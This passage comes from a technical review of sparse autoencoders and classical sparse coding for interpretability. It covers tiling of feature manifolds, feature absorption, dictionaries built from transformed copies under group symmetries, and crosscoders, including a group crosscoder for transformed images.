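For large $n$, the error is close to $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, so doubling the number of latents divides it by about four. The reduction per added latent shrinks even faster. It is 0.033 when going from 4 to 8 latents, 0.005 from 8 to 16, and 0.0006 from 16 to 32. Another latent always reduces the error, but using it for a feature that has no latent yet soon reduces the total error more, unless that feature is very rare.

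The last column of the table covers an SAE with an L1 penalty, which can use two neighbouring latents at once. With at least three directions it can reconstruct every point exactly, leaving only the L1 penalty on the sum of the two activations. That sum averages $\tan(\pi/n)/(\pi/n)$, which falls towards 1 as latents are added, so finer tiling slightly reduces the loss even when reconstruction is already perfect.

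A feature manifold is a feature whose versions form a continuous curve or surface, such as a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The latents divided the circle into arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly with more latents until there were dozens.

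### When tiling crowds out other features

Michaud and colleagues were worried that tiling common features would use up latents that an SAE needs for rarer ones. They treated training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. If feature $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs and receives $n_i$ latents, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on inputs that contain feature $i$ alone. This sum is valid only if each latent serves a single feature and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. They accept that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

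One latent is enough for a feature with a single direction. If all features are like this, the best SAE with $N$ latents gives one to each of the $N$ most common features. For a manifold, the loss can keep falling as it gets more latents. Michaud and colleagues assumed that $L(n)$, the loss on a feature with $n$ latents, falls as $n^{-\beta}$ and that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. A small $\beta$ means that the loss falls slowly as a feature gets more latents, and a large $\alpha$ means that frequencies drop quickly from common features to rare ones.

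At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another brings no gain, so $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for every feature that has latents. It follows that

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\beta < \alpha$, then $\gamma > 1$, and the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents however large the SAE becomes. The number of features with at least one latent then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an SAE with ten times as many latents has latents for about 5.4 times as many features. If $\beta > \alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$.

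A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with $\beta$ far below $\alpha = 0.5$ and gave each of the others a single direction. With 100 million latents, the simulated SAE found only three million features, so about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

A plain circle is a much smaller problem. Its error with one active latent falls as $n^{-2}$, so $\beta = 2$. If every feature were a circle and $\alpha$ were 0.5, the formula for $n_i$ would give about two latents per feature on average in a large SAE. That would halve the number of features the SAE finds, but its efficiency wouldn't fall towards zero. The problem gets worse as features vary in more ways. If a feature varies continuously in $m$ ways, each of $n$ latents covers a patch with a radius of about $n^{-1/m}$, and the squared error falls as $n^{-2/m}$.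 By this estimate, $\beta$ falls below 0.5 only when $m$ exceeds 4, and a feature that varies in orientation, size and hue has $m = 3$.

Michaud and colleagues measured much slower improvement than this on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where $\beta$ was about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. Part of the gap probably comes from the sparsity penalty in their loss, which flattens the curve because it never falls to zero.

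### Do real SAEs tile?

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents in this way, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. To estimate $\alpha$, they ranked latents by how often they fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on a log-log plot, which they read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because the slope in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these numbers would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. They also estimate $\alpha$ at between 0.07 and 0.34 from the rate at which language models improve with size, though they call this estimate highly speculative. A circle with $\beta = 2$ has a $\beta$ larger than any of these values of $\alpha$, so the model doesn't predict that an SAE would waste latents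 on it.

The strongest evidence against runaway tiling comes from features that vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues varied the points' distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, instead of keeping it fixed, the SAEs stopped tiling. The loss levelled off once the SAEs had about two latents per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis.

The reason may lie in the encoder. To separate 16 directions in a plane, a ReLU latent needs a bias that cancels the signal from neighbouring versions of the feature, which is 92% as strong as the signal from its own version. The same bias silences the latent whenever its own version appears at less than 92% of full strength. JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each latent, has the same difficulty and gave the same result. TopK does not have this difficulty, because the ranking of the encoder's outputs need not depend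 on the strength of the input. Michaud and colleagues report no TopK experiments on these shapes, so their reassuring findings may not apply to the TopK SAEs that Erdogan and Lucic use.

Tightly packed latents should also have dictionary vectors with very similar neighbours. Michaud and colleagues found few such vectors in Gemma Scope. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, these neighbours never fired. An SAE with 7,680 latents, trained on the InceptionV1 layer mixed3b, had noticeably more very similar pairs.

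Mixed3b also contains the curve detectors, so we might suspect that the similar latents tile orientation. They could instead be duplicates, since the L1 penalty is the same whether one latent has the value 1 or two identical ones have 0.5 each. Checking whether the members of a pair fire on the same curves or on neighbouring orientations would help to decide. Coarse tiling is also possible without very similar pairs, because in a plane it takes about 26 evenly spaced latents for neighbours to reach a cosine of 0.97.

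Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts with a continuous or cyclic structure, such as years and days of the week. An SAE could represent such a concept by using the same few latents for all its values, or by splitting the values into separate ranges with one latent for each. The SAEs fell between the two. Individual latents favoured particular values, but their ranges overlapped, and reconstructing a concept took many more latents than its subspace had dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution.

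They also tried to group the latents by concept. In a small test with three concepts and three latents for each, the cosine similarity between dictionary vectors did not recover the groups. Statistics on which latents fire together, or rarely fire together, worked better. If the same is true of image features, the latents for rotated versions of a curve may not form a cluster in the dictionary.

### Splitting by orientation, splitting by meaning, and absorption

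Researchers also use the term "feature splitting" for an effect unrelated to symmetry, in which a general latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific ones in a larger SAE. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, where one latent responds to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". Splitting by orientation similarly replaces a general latent with several specific ones, but a single matrix $\rho(g)$, where it exists, turns every feature at 0 degrees into the same feature at 90 degrees. Splits unrelated to symmetry lack this shared structure, so knowing that "mathematics" divides into "algebra" and "geometry" doesn't help predict how "animals" will divide.

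Absorption is a more troublesome failure. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with "S" but did not fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead, and its dictionary vector included some of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed that direction from the vector, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

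They proved that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whenever one feature implies another. Let $f_1$ be the general feature and $f_2$ a specific one that never appears without it, with perpendicular directions of length 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature activates both when $f_2$ is present. It can instead add $f_1$ to the dictionary vector for $f_2$ and switch off the general latent on those inputs. The reconstruction remains exact, but the sum of the latents falls from 2 to 1. Their proof doesn't fix the lengths of the dictionary vectors. If the penalty weights each latent by the length of its dictionary vector, as in Gorton's model, absorption still lowers the penalty, from 2 to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

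Different orientations of a curve don't absorb one another in this way, because a curve at 0 degrees doesn't imply one at 90. But suppose the network also has a direction for "a curve at any orientation". Every oriented curve implies that feature, and the feature never appears without one of them. In Chanin and colleagues' example, the general latent still fires on most words that start with "S". Here, under full absorption, the general latent would never fire, because some oriented latent is active whenever a curve is present. The SAE would have 16 latents for oriented curves and none for curves in general, even though the network represents both. If the 16 orientation-specific parts were perpendicular, the only trace of the shared part would be a cosine of 0.5 between each pair of dictionary vectors.

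## How did earlier sparse coding build transformations into the dictionary?

Researchers working on images found the same redundancy long before sparse autoencoders existed. They used classical sparse coding, which runs a new search for the code of each image patch. When trained on photographs, it learns mostly edge detectors, repeated at many positions, sizes and orientations. In *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011) pointed out that this repetition wastes data as well as dictionary entries, because the method has to learn every copy separately.

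Earlier sparse coding models handle transformations in two main ways. A model can store a few templates and fill its dictionary with transformed copies, so that each part of an image can have its own position and orientation. It can also apply one transformation to the whole sparse sum. Most of this work concerns pixels or sound samples, for which the matrix $\rho(g)$ of a shift or a rotation is known in advance.

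### Dictionaries of tied copies

The oldest version handles shifts. A drum beat sounds the same whenever it occurs, so a model of audio needs one template for the beat and a list of the times at which it starts. Convolutional sparse coding does this by sliding each template along the signal. Ghosh, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations*, write the result as an ordinary dictionary with a special structure:

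$$\Phi = \left[\,\Phi_0 \;\; T\Phi_0 \;\; T^2\Phi_0 \;\; \dots \;\; T^{d-1}\Phi_0\,\right].$$

The columns of $\Phi_0$ are the templates, $T$ shifts a signal by one step (moving the last sample to the front), and $d$ is the number of samples in the signal. Training adjusts only $\Phi_0$, so a beat at any time improves the template used at every time.

Soh (2020), in *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning*, measured how much data convolutional dictionary learning saves. He built signals of 30 samples by adding five randomly shifted and scaled copies of three random templates. From 1,000 such signals, convolutional learning recovered the templates with an error of about 0.05. Ordinary dictionary learning, given the correct total of 90 entries, had an error of about 0.2 on the same signals and about 0.1 on 10,000 signals. The test favours the convolutional method because the data have exactly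 the symmetry it assumes.

Nothing in this construction is specific to shifts. For any finite group $G$ and templates $d_1, \dots, d_K$, the model is

$$x \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{g\in G} a_k(g)\,\rho(g)\,d_k ,$$

where $a_k(g)$ is the strength of template $k$ in the version produced by $g$. The code has one entry for every copy, as in an ordinary dictionary, but the entries now have labels that show which template and which transformation they belong to.

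Bergstra and colleagues built a dictionary from 500 to 4,000 copies of a single small filter, each with a randomly drawn position, rotation, width and height. They trained the filter on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, and it became a Gabor filter, a short striped pattern that responds to edges. On new images, this dictionary needed about half as many coefficients as an ordinary one to reach the same reconstruction error. A hundred training images were more than enough to train the filter, whereas the larger ordinary dictionaries filled up with copies of whole training images.

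Orientation can also vary within a patch. In *Fast Rotational Sparse Coding*, McCann, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2018) made patches by adding two copies of the same line at random angles. Rotating each patch upright beforehand cannot help, because no single rotation makes both lines upright. An ordinary dictionary with two entries learned blurry circular patterns and had a mean squared error of 10.35. A dictionary made of rotated copies of one template recovered the line, with an error of 3.64.

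The template update also had to change. If a patch uses the template at 60 degrees, the algorithm turns the relevant part of the patch back by 60 degrees before using it to improve the template. Otherwise the update would average the same line over many angles.

The comparison on real photographs is less one-sided, because a rotational code has to store an angle with each coefficient. McCann and colleagues therefore also compared rotational codes with one active entry against ordinary codes with two. The rotational codes still had lower error, but only when the dictionary had fewer than about 30 templates.

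### Why transforming the input permutes the code

The labels are useful only if the code changes predictably when the input is transformed. A dictionary of tied copies meets this condition if $\rho(g)$ is orthogonal (it preserves lengths and angles) and each input has a unique best code.

Define the cost of a code $a$ for an input $x$ as

$$E_x(a) = \Big\lVert x - \sum_{k,g} a_k(g)\,\rho(g)d_k \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{k,g}|a_k(g)| .$$

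Now transform the input by some group element $u$, so that $x$ becomes $\rho(u)x$.

1. Take $\rho(u)$ out of the reconstruction error. Since $\rho(g) = \rho(u)\rho(u^{-1}g)$, the error vector is

$$\rho(u)x - \sum_{k,g} a_k(g)\rho(g)d_k = \rho(u)\Big(x - \sum_{k,g} a_k(g)\,\rho(u^{-1}g)\,d_k\Big).$$

2. Drop the $\rho(u)$ in front. An orthogonal matrix doesn't change the length of a vector, so the squared error stays the same without it.

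3. Rename the group elements. Put $g = ug'$. As $g$ runs through the whole group, so does $g'$, and the sum becomes $\sum_{k,g'} a_k(ug')\,\rho(g')\,d_k$. This is the reconstruction of the *original* input from a code $a'$ with $a'_k(g') = a_k(ug')$.

4. Compare the penalties. The code $a'$ contains the same numbers as $a$ in a different order, so the sum of their absolute values is the same.

Together these steps give $E_{\rho(u)x}(a) = E_x(a')$. If $a^*$ is the only best code for $x$, the only best code for $\rho(u)x$ is therefore

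$$a_k(g) = a^*_k(u^{-1}g).$$

With 16 rotations, turning the input by 22.5 degrees moves every coefficient one place within its own template without changing its size. McCann and colleagues use the same reordering for codes with a fixed number of nonzero entries, which works because reordering a code doesn't change that number.

The best code may not be unique. For example, a dictionary with one entry per rotation lists each version of a straight line twice, and the L1 penalty doesn't determine how to divide a coefficient between identical entries. The permutation still turns the set of best codes for $x$ into the set of best codes for $\rho(u)x$, but the algorithm may pick codes from the two sets that the permutation doesn't match. Listing each distinct version once removes this source of ambiguity.

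The proof also requires the copies to form complete orbits. Bergstra and colleagues drew their transformations at random, so rotating a copy generally gives a pattern outside the dictionary. The change in the code can therefore match the formula only approximately.

*Group Equivariant Sparse Coding* (Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen, 2023) avoids the uniqueness condition by analyzing how an algorithm reaches its answer. In its model of the visual cortex, each dictionary entry is a simulated neuron. The image excites each neuron according to how well it matches the neuron's dictionary vector, and active neurons inhibit others whose vectors overlap with theirs. All neurons start at zero, and from there the equations for their activity have only one solution. The solution for a transformed image is the solution for the original image with the neurons permuted. The two codes are therefore the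 same up to that permutation at every moment, even if several codes would be equally good at the end.

The group structure also makes this computation cheaper. For a single template $d$, the overlap between two copies is

$$\langle \rho(g)d,\; \rho(h)d\rangle = \langle d,\; \rho(g^{-1}h)\,d\rangle ,$$

which depends only on the transformation that leads from one copy to the other. Sixteen rotated copies have 256 pairwise overlaps, but 16 numbers are enough to describe them.

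Shewmake and colleagues tested the model on synthetic scenes of moving objects. They built the dictionary by translating a Gabor filter and generated the scenes from it, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that the model suits natural images. Their proof for inferred codes covers only transformations of the whole image. If one object moves, the model can generate the new scene by moving that object's coefficients, but the algorithm may not infer those coefficients from the scene. The object may now overlap another one, which changes how the neurons representing the two objects inhibit each other.

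Sparse autoencoders don't search for the best code at all, but the argument carries over to them. A standard search algorithm repeats the step

$$z \;\leftarrow\; S\big((I - \eta\,\Phi^\top\Phi)\,z + \eta\,\Phi^\top x\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $S$ moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, setting small entries to zero. *Learning unfolded networks with a cyclic group structure* (2022) describes how to turn each repetition into a network layer. Starting from $z = 0$, the first layer computes $S(\eta\,\Phi^\top x)$. For codes without negative entries, $S$ is a ReLU with a negative bias, so this is the encoder of an SAE whose encoder weights equal its dictionary vectors.

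If the dictionary consists of tied copies, the entry for copy $g$ of template $k$ depends on $\langle\rho(g)d_k,\, x\rangle$. If $\rho(u)$ is orthogonal, replacing $x$ by $\rho(u)x$ gives $\langle\rho(u^{-1}g)d_k,\, x\rangle$, which was the value for copy $u^{-1}g$. Transforming the input therefore permutes the entries exactly, and this doesn't depend on a unique optimum. It also holds under a TopK rule, apart from ties, because reordering the entries doesn't change which values are largest.

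### One operator for the whole image

Chau, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling Images with Lie Group Transformations and Sparse Coding*, chose the other remedy. They first form an ordinary sparse sum and then transform all of it:

$$I = T(s)\,\Phi\,\alpha + \text{noise}.$$

Here $I$ is the image, $\Phi$ is a dictionary of shapes, $\alpha$ is a sparse, nonnegative code, and $s$ is a short list of numbers specifying the transformation. Transforming the image by $T(u)$ gives $T(u)I \approx T(s+u)\Phi\alpha$. This changes $s$ but not $\alpha$, so the model separates what is in the image from how it is turned or shifted.

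This model learns its transformations from data, unlike the models with tied copies above. Learning an arbitrary matrix for every value of $s$ would be infeasible, so Chau and colleagues restrict $T(s)$ to a compact, connected and commutative Lie group. A Lie group is a group whose elements vary smoothly, such as rotations by any angle. Compact implies here that each transformation eventually returns to its starting point, connected means that a smooth path leads from the identity to every element, and commutative means that order doesn't matter. Every such group is a torus, so each element can be written as a list of $n$ angles.

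For these groups, a result from representation theory gives the matrices a very simple form. The Peter–Weyl theorem implies that any length-preserving linear action of a compact group splits into separate pieces that cannot be split further. When the group is commutative and the data are real numbers, each piece is either a direction that never changes or a plane that rotates. In a suitable basis, $T(s)$ therefore consists of 2×2 rotations:

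$$T(s) = W R(s) W^\top, \qquad R_l(s) = \begin{pmatrix}\cos(\omega_l^\top s) & -\sin(\omega_l^\top s)\\ \sin(\omega_l^\top s) & \cos(\omega_l^\top s)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $W$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each pair of them spans one plane. Each entry of $\omega_l$ is the number of times plane $l$ turns when the corresponding angle in $s$ goes once around. The entries must be whole numbers so that a full circle brings every plane back to where it began.

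Shifting a periodic signal is the most familiar case. Moving the wave $\cos(\omega t)$ by $s$ gives

$$\cos(\omega(t-s)) = \cos(\omega s)\cos(\omega t) + \sin(\omega s)\sin(\omega t),$$

so the wave stays in the plane spanned by $\cos(\omega t)$ and $\sin(\omega t)$ and turns through the angle $\omega s$. A shift mixes all the samples of a signal, but it never mixes two frequencies. Chau and colleagues fix the frequencies in advance and learn the planes.

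The four curve neurons from the earlier example split in a similar way, though not completely. Their quarter turn leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, rotates the plane spanned by (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) by 90 degrees, and maps the remaining direction, (1, −1, 1, −1), to its negative. A direction cannot turn smoothly into its negative on its own while keeping its length, so this quarter turn doesn't belong to any continuous family of rotations of the four activations. It doesn't even have a real square root, because its determinant is −1 and the square of a real matrix cannot have a negative determinant. This confirms that the four neurons cannot support eight rotations, whatever their response curves.

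Finding $s$ and $\alpha$ together is harder than finding either alone. A wrong guess for the angle makes the wrong shapes look best, and early in training many angles look about equally good. Chau and colleagues therefore don't commit to one value of $s$. For each image, their algorithm:

1. starts from an initial code $\alpha$ and calculates how probable every value of $s$ on a grid is, given the image and that code;
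2. improves $\alpha$ by a gradient step averaged over all those values, weighted by probability;
3. repeats both steps until $\alpha$ settles, then updates $\Phi$ and $W$ with gradients averaged in the same way.

Choosing the single most probable $s$ instead of averaging led to worse results. Averaging is feasible because there are only two transformation parameters. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters $n$. A grid with 50 values per parameter has 2,500 points for two parameters and more than six million for four.

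The main tests used MNIST handwritten digits. Chau and colleagues made 60,000 images by randomly translating one example of each digit, and another 60,000 by randomly rotating and scaling the same examples. With ten dictionary entries, the model learned the ten digits and the correct transformations in both cases. The rotations in the training images covered only −75 to 75 degrees, but the learned operator could rotate digits through a full circle. This follows from the assumed structure, because planes and frequencies that are correct for small angles also hold for larger ones.

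On the original MNIST images, with no known transformation applied, the model learned horizontal stretching and shearing. It also learned only nine digits, because it could make a "1" by squeezing a "0". A narrower prior on $s$, which discourages large transformations, could bring the "1" back. The data alone evidently don't determine whether two images show different shapes or the same shape transformed.

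The gain in reconstruction also depends on the data. On the translated digits, the signal-to-noise ratio was 28.5, compared with 2.2 for ordinary sparse coding with the same number of entries. On the original MNIST images with 100 entries, it was 16.7, compared with 15.3. Most of these digits are already upright and centred, so there is less variation for an operator to model.

The restriction to a torus rules out several important groups. The exact model can't cover reflections, because they aren't connected to the identity, or translations combined with rotations, because they don't commute. Dihedral groups have both problems. Scaling is also excluded because it isn't periodic, although the model learned it well enough over the range in the data. More fundamentally, one operator for the whole image can't describe McCann and colleagues' pairs of lines with a single line template, because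 the two lines rotate independently.

### Making rotation cheap

Dictionaries of tied copies don't have that problem, but they are slow to train. McCann and colleagues cite an earlier method for arbitrary transformations that took one to two days to process 2,000 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Most of that time went into repeatedly transforming images.

They reduced this computation with a steerable basis, a set of patterns that are simple to rotate. They divided a circular patch into rings and placed waves $e^{it\theta}$ on each ring, where $\theta$ is the angle around the centre and $t$ is the whole number of cycles the wave completes around the ring. Rotating the patch by $\theta_0$ multiplies each wave by $e^{-it\theta_0}$ without changing its shape. The rotation matrix is diagonal in this basis, so each rotation takes one multiplication per basis pattern. These are the same rotating planes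 as in Chau and colleagues' model, written with complex numbers and chosen by hand instead of learned.

On a grid of pixels, the basis is only nearly orthogonal and cannot represent every patch. For example, it has only 95 patterns for a circular patch with 97 pixels. The rotated patches look about as good as those from standard interpolation, and computing them is more than twice as fast. McCann and colleagues could process 10,000 patches of 11 by 11 pixels in 45 seconds.

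That was fast enough to test on texture classification. They trained a separate dictionary on upright images of each of 24 textures, such as fabric and tile, then assigned each rotated image to the texture whose dictionary best reconstructed its patches. Rotational dictionaries classified every test image correctly, while ordinary dictionaries got 44% right, or 56% when trained on randomly rotated patches. Several standard neural networks also exceeded 99%, so the result is mainly evidence that building rotation into a dictionary can work much better than training an ordinary one on rotated examples.

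### Learning which copies to include

A fixed list of rotations and sizes may not match what occurs in the data. One could instead give each template $F_k$ its own transformation in each image, $I = \sum_k w_k\,T(x_k)\,F_k$, and search for the best parameters $x_k$. Gklezakos and Rao (2017), in *Transformational Sparse Coding*, found this search intractable because the error has many shallow local minima, and the search usually settles on small transformations close to the identity.

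Their solution was a set of trees, each with a template at its root and branches that apply learned transformations to it. Each branch has six parameters, which control how it shifts, rotates and scales the template and distorts it in two other ways. The transformations are the same for all images, so the leaves form a dictionary in which transformed copies of the same template are tied together. Sharing the transformations also makes them easier to find, because averaging the error over thousands of patches smooths out many local minima.

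On 10 by 10 patches of natural images, a dictionary of eight templates with eight copies each used less than a fifth as many free parameters as one with 64 independent entries, but its error was higher (1.89 compared with 1.72) and its codes were slightly less sparse. When all 64 entries were copies of a single template, the error rose to 2.13, about 25% more than the 1.71 of ordinary sparse coding.

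This seems to conflict with Bergstra and colleagues, whose single template beat the ordinary dictionary. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference. They used only 5,000 whole images of 1,024 pixels each, too few to learn hundreds of independent entries well. Small patches are plentiful and much easier to learn from, so an ordinary dictionary has less to gain from sharing. In Soh's experiment, ten times as much data halved the error of ordinary learning, which fits this explanation.

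A tree can be learned without specifying in advance which transformations are common. However, transforming the input no longer permutes the code exactly, because the learned transformations don't form a group. For example, rotating the input by 10 degrees maps one leaf to another only if the tree contains a leaf rotated 10 degrees from the first.

### Continuous groups without listing copies

All these dictionaries contain a finite number of copies. For a continuous group, no finite list is complete, and a finer list makes the search for a code more expensive. Soh's method avoids the list by changing what the code is. For each template $d_k$, it uses one matrix in place of many coefficients:

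$$x \approx \sum_k Z_k\,d_k, \qquad Z_k = \sum_i c_i\,\rho(g_i).$$

The matrix $Z_k$ combines the strengths $c_i$ and the transformations $g_i$. Its size depends on the dimension of the data, not on the number of group elements.

Without a penalty, $Z_k$ could turn almost any template into almost any input. Soh therefore charges each matrix its atomic norm, the smallest total strength with which transformations from the group can produce it:

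$$\lVert Z\rVert_G = \inf\{\,t \ge 0 : Z \in t\cdot \mathrm{conv}(G)\,\}.$$

The convex hull $\mathrm{conv}(G)$ is the set of all weighted averages of the group's matrices. When the group consists of whole-number shifts and their negatives, this norm is the ordinary L1 penalty on the coefficients, so the method includes convolutional sparse coding as a special case.

Rotations of a plane show what changes for a continuous group. Their weighted averages have the form

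$$Z = \begin{pmatrix}a & -b\\ b & a\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a^2+b^2\le 1,$$

and the norm of such a matrix is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. With one template of length 1, a point on the unit circle therefore costs exactly 1 at every angle. An SAE that tiles the circle only approaches that cost as it adds latents.

However, two curves in this plane can produce the same matrix as a single stronger curve between them, so the ambiguity that affects SAEs remains.

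Training alternates between finding the matrices with the templates fixed and finding the templates with the matrices fixed. The first step is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global one, and the second is a least-squares problem. The joint problem is not convex, which is also true of ordinary dictionary learning. For continuous shifts, the first step is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem over matrices without negative eigenvalues. General-purpose software exists for solving such programs.

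Soh applied this to 1,000 short segments of a heart recording. With one to four templates, the method learned spikes like those of a heartbeat. An ordinary dictionary with 201 entries contained many shapes that didn't look like spikes. Spacing the copies more finely also seemed to raise the template's peak, from about 0.5 with only whole-number shifts to 0.7 after adding half-steps and 0.8 with quarter-steps or continuous shifts. Soh suggests that a coarse set of copies favours a blunter template because it has to cover the positions in between, but he doesn't rule out an effect of random starting points.

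Solving for continuous shifts took longer per iteration than listing a few intermediate positions, so Soh recommends the list when a few are enough. The matrix $Z_k$ also doesn't generally show which transformations it combines. Soh points out that one can learn the templates without knowing this, but reading off a feature's orientation requires decomposing the matrix afterwards, which is hard in general.

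The method also needs a usable description of the convex hull, and for many groups none is known. Ghosh and colleagues used the Peter–Weyl theorem to extend the method to compact groups, including non-commutative ones, whose actions can split into pieces larger than planes. For rotations in three dimensions, they had to replace the hull with a slightly larger set that is easier to compute with.

### Why these methods do not transfer directly to activations

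Most of these methods start from a known $\rho(g)$. For pixels, it can be derived from the geometry of the transformation. For a layer of a trained network, a researcher can rotate the image and record the activations before and after, but there is no formula for the matrix that connects them, and an exact matrix may not exist.

Even an exact matrix need not be orthogonal. Suppose one neuron responds to a curve facing left, and another responds twice as strongly to its mirror image. A curve of strength $s$ produces the activations $(s, 0)$ and its reflection produces $(0, 2s)$, so reflection acts by

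$$\rho = \begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This is a valid group action because $\rho^2$ is the identity, but $\rho$ doubles the length of one vector and halves that of another. With the template $d = (1, 0)$, its copy $\rho d = (0, 2)$, and an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the best coefficient is $s - 0.2$ for the left-facing curve and $s - 0.05$ for its mirror image, or zero if that would be negative. A faint curve with $s = 0.1$ therefore activates a latent only when it faces right.

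Dividing the second activation by two fixes this example. For any exact action of a finite group, some change of coordinates makes every matrix orthogonal, but finding that change requires knowing the action.

An approximate symmetry is harder to correct for. If $\rho(g)$ predicts the transformed activations with some error, the tied copies inherit that error, and correcting one copy requires changing the template or the matrix for all of them. Errors can also accumulate when copies are made by applying a fitted matrix several times. An ordinary dictionary avoids these problems by fitting each copy separately, but it keeps the redundancy that tying was meant to remove.

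Chau and colleagues' model comes closest to what activations require, because it learns the operator. But it assumes an exactly orthogonal action of a torus, which excludes reflections, and it has to infer the transformation of every image. That inference is unnecessary with a trained network, since the researcher chooses how to transform the input. The two main symmetry-aware models for activations both use known transformations. Erdogan and Lucic fit a matrix to the activations before and after a known rotation, while Gorton's group crosscoder learns a separate dictionary vector for each transformed version of the input instead of a matrix.

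## How does a group crosscoder find transformed copies, and what did it find?

Researchers can tell which latents are transformed copies of one another by comparing the dictionary vectors that a group crosscoder learns for each transformation. Gorton adapted the group crosscoder from the crosscoder, a dictionary model that Anthropic researchers designed to compare the layers of language models.

### Crosscoders

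Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, were dealing with a different kind of repetition. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, every layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can use. A feature computed in an early layer can therefore persist through many later ones, and separate SAEs for those layers each have to find it again. A crosscoder computes one sparse code from all the layers and uses it to reconstruct all of them. If $h^l(x)$ is the activation vector of layer $l$, then

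$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_{\text{enc}} + \sum_l W^l_{\text{enc}}\, h^l(x)\Big), \qquad \hat h^l(x) = b^l_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i D^l_i .$$

The dictionary vector of latent $i$ is now a stack of blocks $D^1_i, D^2_i, \dots$, one for each layer. The latent has a single value $z_i$, but its direction can differ from layer to layer. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that most latents' directions changed substantially with depth, even across layers where their blocks kept a large norm. For the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, but at large computing budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

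Blocks can also stand for different versions of a model instead of layers. The same team trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of two versions of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one before and one after fine-tuning. Almost all latents had substantial blocks for both versions, while four to five thousand were specific to each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses one block for each of several snapshots from a language model's training to track when features appear.

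### One image in 32 versions

Gorton submitted her paper on 31 October 2024, six days after the crosscoder note appeared. In her version, the blocks stand for group elements. The vectors to reconstruct all come from one layer of one network, and they are the activations $h(gx)$ for every transformed version of an image $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\, h(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h(gx) = b^{(g)}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i D^{(g)}_i \quad\text{for every } g \in G .$$

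Training minimises the average over images of

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{g\in G} \big\lVert h(gx) - \hat h(gx)\big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert D_i\rVert, \qquad \lVert D_i\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{g\in G} \lVert D^{(g)}_i\rVert^2}\, .$$

The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE and receives only $h(x)$, the activations for the untransformed image. The activations for the transformed images are only reconstruction targets. The decoder has $|G|$ blocks per latent, one for each element of the group. If $h(x)$ has $n$ entries and the group has 32 elements, each latent has $33n$ weights, compared with $2n$ in an ordinary SAE.

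Using a single image as input makes the latents easier to examine. Researchers often find out what a latent detects by optimising an image to activate it strongly. Gorton points out that this works here just as it does for an ordinary SAE, but would take much more computation if the encoder took in all 32 versions.

The restriction may also mean that a group crosscoder needs a larger dictionary to perform as well. Lindsey and colleagues tested a similar restriction on layers, computing each latent from one layer and using it to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. This model needed a dictionary three to four times as large to match the unrestricted crosscoder. Nobody has published a comparable measurement for group crosscoders.

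To see what a block contains, suppose that latent $i$ is the only active latent on a set of images, and ignore the biases and the penalty. The block that minimises the error is then

$$D^{(g)}_i = \frac{\sum_x z_i(x)\, h(gx)}{\sum_x z_i(x)^2},$$

which is a weighted average of the activations for the transformed images. This describes the transformed feature well if those activations are similar each time. If two images have the same activations before a rotation and different ones after it, the block falls between the two and fits neither.

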